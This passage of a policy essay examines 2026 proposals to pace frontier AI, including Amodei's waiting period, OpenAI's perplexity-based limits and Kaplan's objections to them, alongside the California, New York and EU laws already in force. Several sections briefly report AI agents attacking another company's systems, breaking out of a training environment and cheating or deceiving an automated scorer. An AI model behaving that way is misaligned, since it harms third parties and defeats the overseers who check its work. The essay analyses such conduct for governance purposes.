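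Kapoor and Narayanan evidently wrote their reply to Thompson before the intrusion, because they describe as a rumour an order on voluntary testing that Trump had signed by June. They write about people who misuse AI and say little about a company's own agents attacking somebody else. Kaplan knew of the intrusion and still preferred regulation to a ban. But he wanted independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve at least the more powerful" systems, which is more than American law required.

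### Measures that both sides could accept

Supporters of a ban and supporters of resilience already want some of the same things.

| Measure | Supporters of a treaty | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and audits for AI companies | The draft treaty requires reports on training and provides for resident auditors | They list both as common ground |
| Testing models before release | Scher and colleagues want more funding for it | It could give defenders time to prepare |
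| Export controls on AI chips | They keep chips where inspectors can track them | A modest step, though weak against misuse |
| Better protection for critical infrastructure | MIRI would use a pause to build it | It is central to their programme |

Kapoor and Narayanan also count legal protection for outside safety researchers as common ground. Each side has proposed further measures that the other has little reason to oppose, such as screening DNA orders, protecting whistleblowers and setting up an emergency line between American and Chinese officials. The early stages of MIRI's suggested path to a treaty are also mostly modest. The two countries would count their own chips, tell each other about major training runs and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

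The two sides disagree about binding limits on training. A conditional rule, which governments would agree on now but apply only once a stated ability or warning sign appeared, might narrow the disagreement. It would be less "extraordinary" by Kapoor and Narayanan's first criterion, because it would restrict companies only after evidence of danger. Scher and colleagues would worry that the evidence might come too late, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and a model that is already dangerous is harder to control than one that nobody has trained. The rule would therefore have to take effect well before models became dangerous, and the earlier it did, the more it would resemble the precautionary limits that Kapoor and Narayanan oppose.

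## The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI

In the second half of 2026, AI companies and their employees began to propose conditional rules themselves. They called the idea pacing, which means slowing the improvement of frontier AI (the most capable models at any time) enough for safety work to keep up. Pacing falls between a ban and the 2016 decision to wait.

### From an open letter to two plans

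On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

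The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but whatever the others do, each does better by not slowing down, so none of them does. A binding agreement would solve the problem, but competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products.

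Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the letter and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the July intrusion had shown what misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no more misaligned could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

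Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

He also said he had not supported slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI, so extra time would have achieved little. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Robin Hanson's argument for waiting until there are real systems to study, except that Amodei thinks those systems now exist.

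*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), one of two more detailed plans published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still opposes a general pause, because he thinks AI can be built safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

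The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

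### The parts of a conditional rule

Neither plan yet has all four things a conditional rule needs: a measurement, a threshold, a requirement that applies once a model reaches the threshold, and somebody to decide whether the company has met that requirement.

| Part | Amodei's waiting period | OpenAI's evolving limits |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A new model's capabilities | Perplexity, a score for predicting text |
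| Threshold | "Significantly greater" capabilities, with no number | No number, but the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor models |
| Requirement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve later ones | Show that safeguards are sufficient |
| Who decides | A qualified agency could lengthen the wait | Not stated |

Amodei's wait would end after a fixed time, whether or not safety research had progressed, unless the agency extended it. OpenAI's limit would last until a company had adequate safeguards, which could take a month or never happen. OpenAI's limit offers more protection in principle, but only if someone other than the company judges the safeguards.

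In either case, the threshold has to be well below the level that worries people. Suppose models become dangerous at 100 points on some scale, tests can be wrong by 10 points, and each new model can gain 15 points on the last. A model that scores 75 might really be at 85, and its successor could then reach 100, so the threshold has to be 75. If AI-driven research doubled the gain per model to 30 points, the threshold would have to fall to 60. Companies therefore need a lower threshold when progress speeds up, which is also when they have the most to lose by accepting one.

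### Waiting 60 to 90 days

AI companies have used AI in their research for years, for example to write code that filters data. The extreme case is what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it. His proposed waiting period is meant to separate this from the way companies already use AI in research.

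The waiting period would begin when a company finished training a model significantly more capable than existing ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, the company's staff could test the new model but could not use it to make future frontier models more capable. They would continue that research with the older model. A government agency could extend the waiting period substantially.

How much time this gains depends on how much better the new model is at research. Take a 60-day wait:

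- If the new model would make research 20% faster, 60 days with the old one achieve what would have taken 50 days with the new one. The wait costs 10 days.
- If it would double the speed of research, the wait costs 30 days.
- If it would make research ten times faster, the wait costs 54 days.

The wait is therefore a small burden while models improve gradually, but a large one if a new model can suddenly do most of the work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

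Amodei may overestimate how much time a waiting period would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continued with an AI model only slightly behind the newest. A straight line through those two results suggests that gaining a full year would take a wait of about six months. These figures are rough, since the group's own forecasts moved by more than a year during 2026, but they suggest that gaining the year or two Amodei estimates would require the agency to use its power to extend the wait.

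Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, rather than the recommended 60 to 90 days. Amodei says the company might lengthen it over time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month. The company also delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says this helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That is some evidence that companies can use extra time well, although the count doesn't show how serious the issues were.

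The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he calculates that if AI were six generations from escaping control, six waits would gain 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, but Gould and Bostock's result is lower because progress would continue during the waits. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do. That conclusion depends heavily on whether stopping would lower the total risk or give the lead to someone less careful, which is where he and Amodei disagree.

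A law would also have to define "significantly greater" capabilities carefully. Ten models that each improved on the last by 5% would add up to a 63% improvement, possibly without triggering a wait. Measuring each model against the last one that went through a wait would close this loophole. Separating research on capabilities from research on safety would be harder, because a program that finds errors in training code helps with both.

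### Perplexity as a yardstick

Eight days before Altman and Brockman's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers measure progress by how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of text. The proposed measure is perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A lower perplexity means better prediction.

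Suppose a model reads three tokens of text it has never seen. Just before reading each token, it gave the first a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8.

- Multiply the probabilities: 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64.
- Take the cube root, because there are three tokens: 1/4.
- Turn it upside down: the perplexity is 4.

The model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

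OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose only from about 37% to 47%, although the models' abilities changed greatly.

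This makes it hard to choose a threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a comment by MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Nobody could say what a model at a seemingly precise limit of 0.70 would be able to do.

Better training methods would weaken the computing limits in MIRI's draft treaty every year. One advantage of a limit on perplexity is that it would still apply to a model that reached the same score with less computing power.

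### Jared Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons it would make a poor limit.

His first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding good answers. Jared Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on a capabilities index that Anthropic uses. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

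| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o1 the same, and would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. thezvi notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so a limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have had little effect on most of the progress since.

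The second objection is that companies could change their scores by changing the training or the test. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are not comparable. A shared test would make them comparable, but the companies would have to keep it out of their training data. Even a score that no one has manipulated can mislead, because perplexity scores improve with confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows this mathematically.

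Jared Kaplan's last objection, and probably his most important, is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. OpenAI traced some of its agents' cheating in July to rewards they had received in training, and a limit on perplexity might encourage more such training.

The best available estimate suggests that a limit would slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that the capabilities of open models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, two years of progress would take nearly four years under a limit, a much longer delay than Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait. But Ivanov doubts that the result would apply to those companies, and if they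 could no longer improve pretraining, they would presumably spend the money on reinforcement learning instead.

Jared Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but his figures are strong evidence against relying on perplexity alone. Pachocki had suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements", not on loss alone. Kaplan favours combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. A rule that took effect when any one of these passed a threshold would be harder to game but would produce more false alarms.

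### Who would benefit from the rules?

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which occurs when companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, had made a related criticism of the September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He concludes that the industry should not regulate itself, which is an argument for stronger government.

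The companies could benefit in at least two ways. First, compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of revenue at smaller rivals. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Second, an agreement to slow down would let all the leading companies spend less on training without fear of losing customers to a better model, which is the kind of arrangement that competition law exists partly to prevent.

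The charge fits the waiting period less well, because the waiting period would apply to models that advance the frontier. It would mostly bind the leading companies and give the rest time to catch up. METR's estimate that AI has greatly accelerated Anthropic's research suggests that Anthropic would give up more than most. Lawmakers could answer much of Sacks's criticism by exempting small developers and letting an independent agency set the thresholds.

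OpenAI's proposal is more open to the criticism because it names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies later agree on numerical limits, but so far they have not. By its own account, OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a training environment, and lost ground to competitors as a result. But pausing once, on its own terms, is weak evidence that a company would obey a limit for years.

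### What is already in force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord is not a conditional rule, because these dates don't depend on what AI can do, but the auditors could later check whether companies were following such a rule.

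California's law SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

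New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, the closest any of these laws comes to a power to stop a dangerous model.

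In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They called on companies to agree on a framework immediately, so even they did not think their own laws were enough. None of the three laws limits how capable a model may become or makes a company wait before using one.

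### Misuse or loss of control?

| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Little direct effect, since it restricts only research use | Its main purpose |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Would also limit what a misuser could obtain | Their main purpose |
| Evaluators inside companies | Can check safeguards against misuse | Can check training and monitoring |
| White House Accord | Depends on what the auditors examine | Depends on what the auditors examine |
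| California and New York laws | Cover help with making weapons | Cover models that evade their developer's control |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Covers weapons and cyberattacks | Covers loss of control |

The pacing proposals mainly address loss of control. The laws cover both loss of control and misuse, but they rely mostly on plans and reports. A company could obey the waiting period and still sell its new model on the first day to someone who planned to misuse it. None of these measures would do much about the cheap open models used in many of the attacks of autumn 2026.

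The laws also have gaps on loss of control. California requires a report when a model that has escaped control kills or injures someone, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July intrusion injured nobody, and the agents mostly tried to deceive an automated scorer, so a company could argue that it did not have to report such an event.
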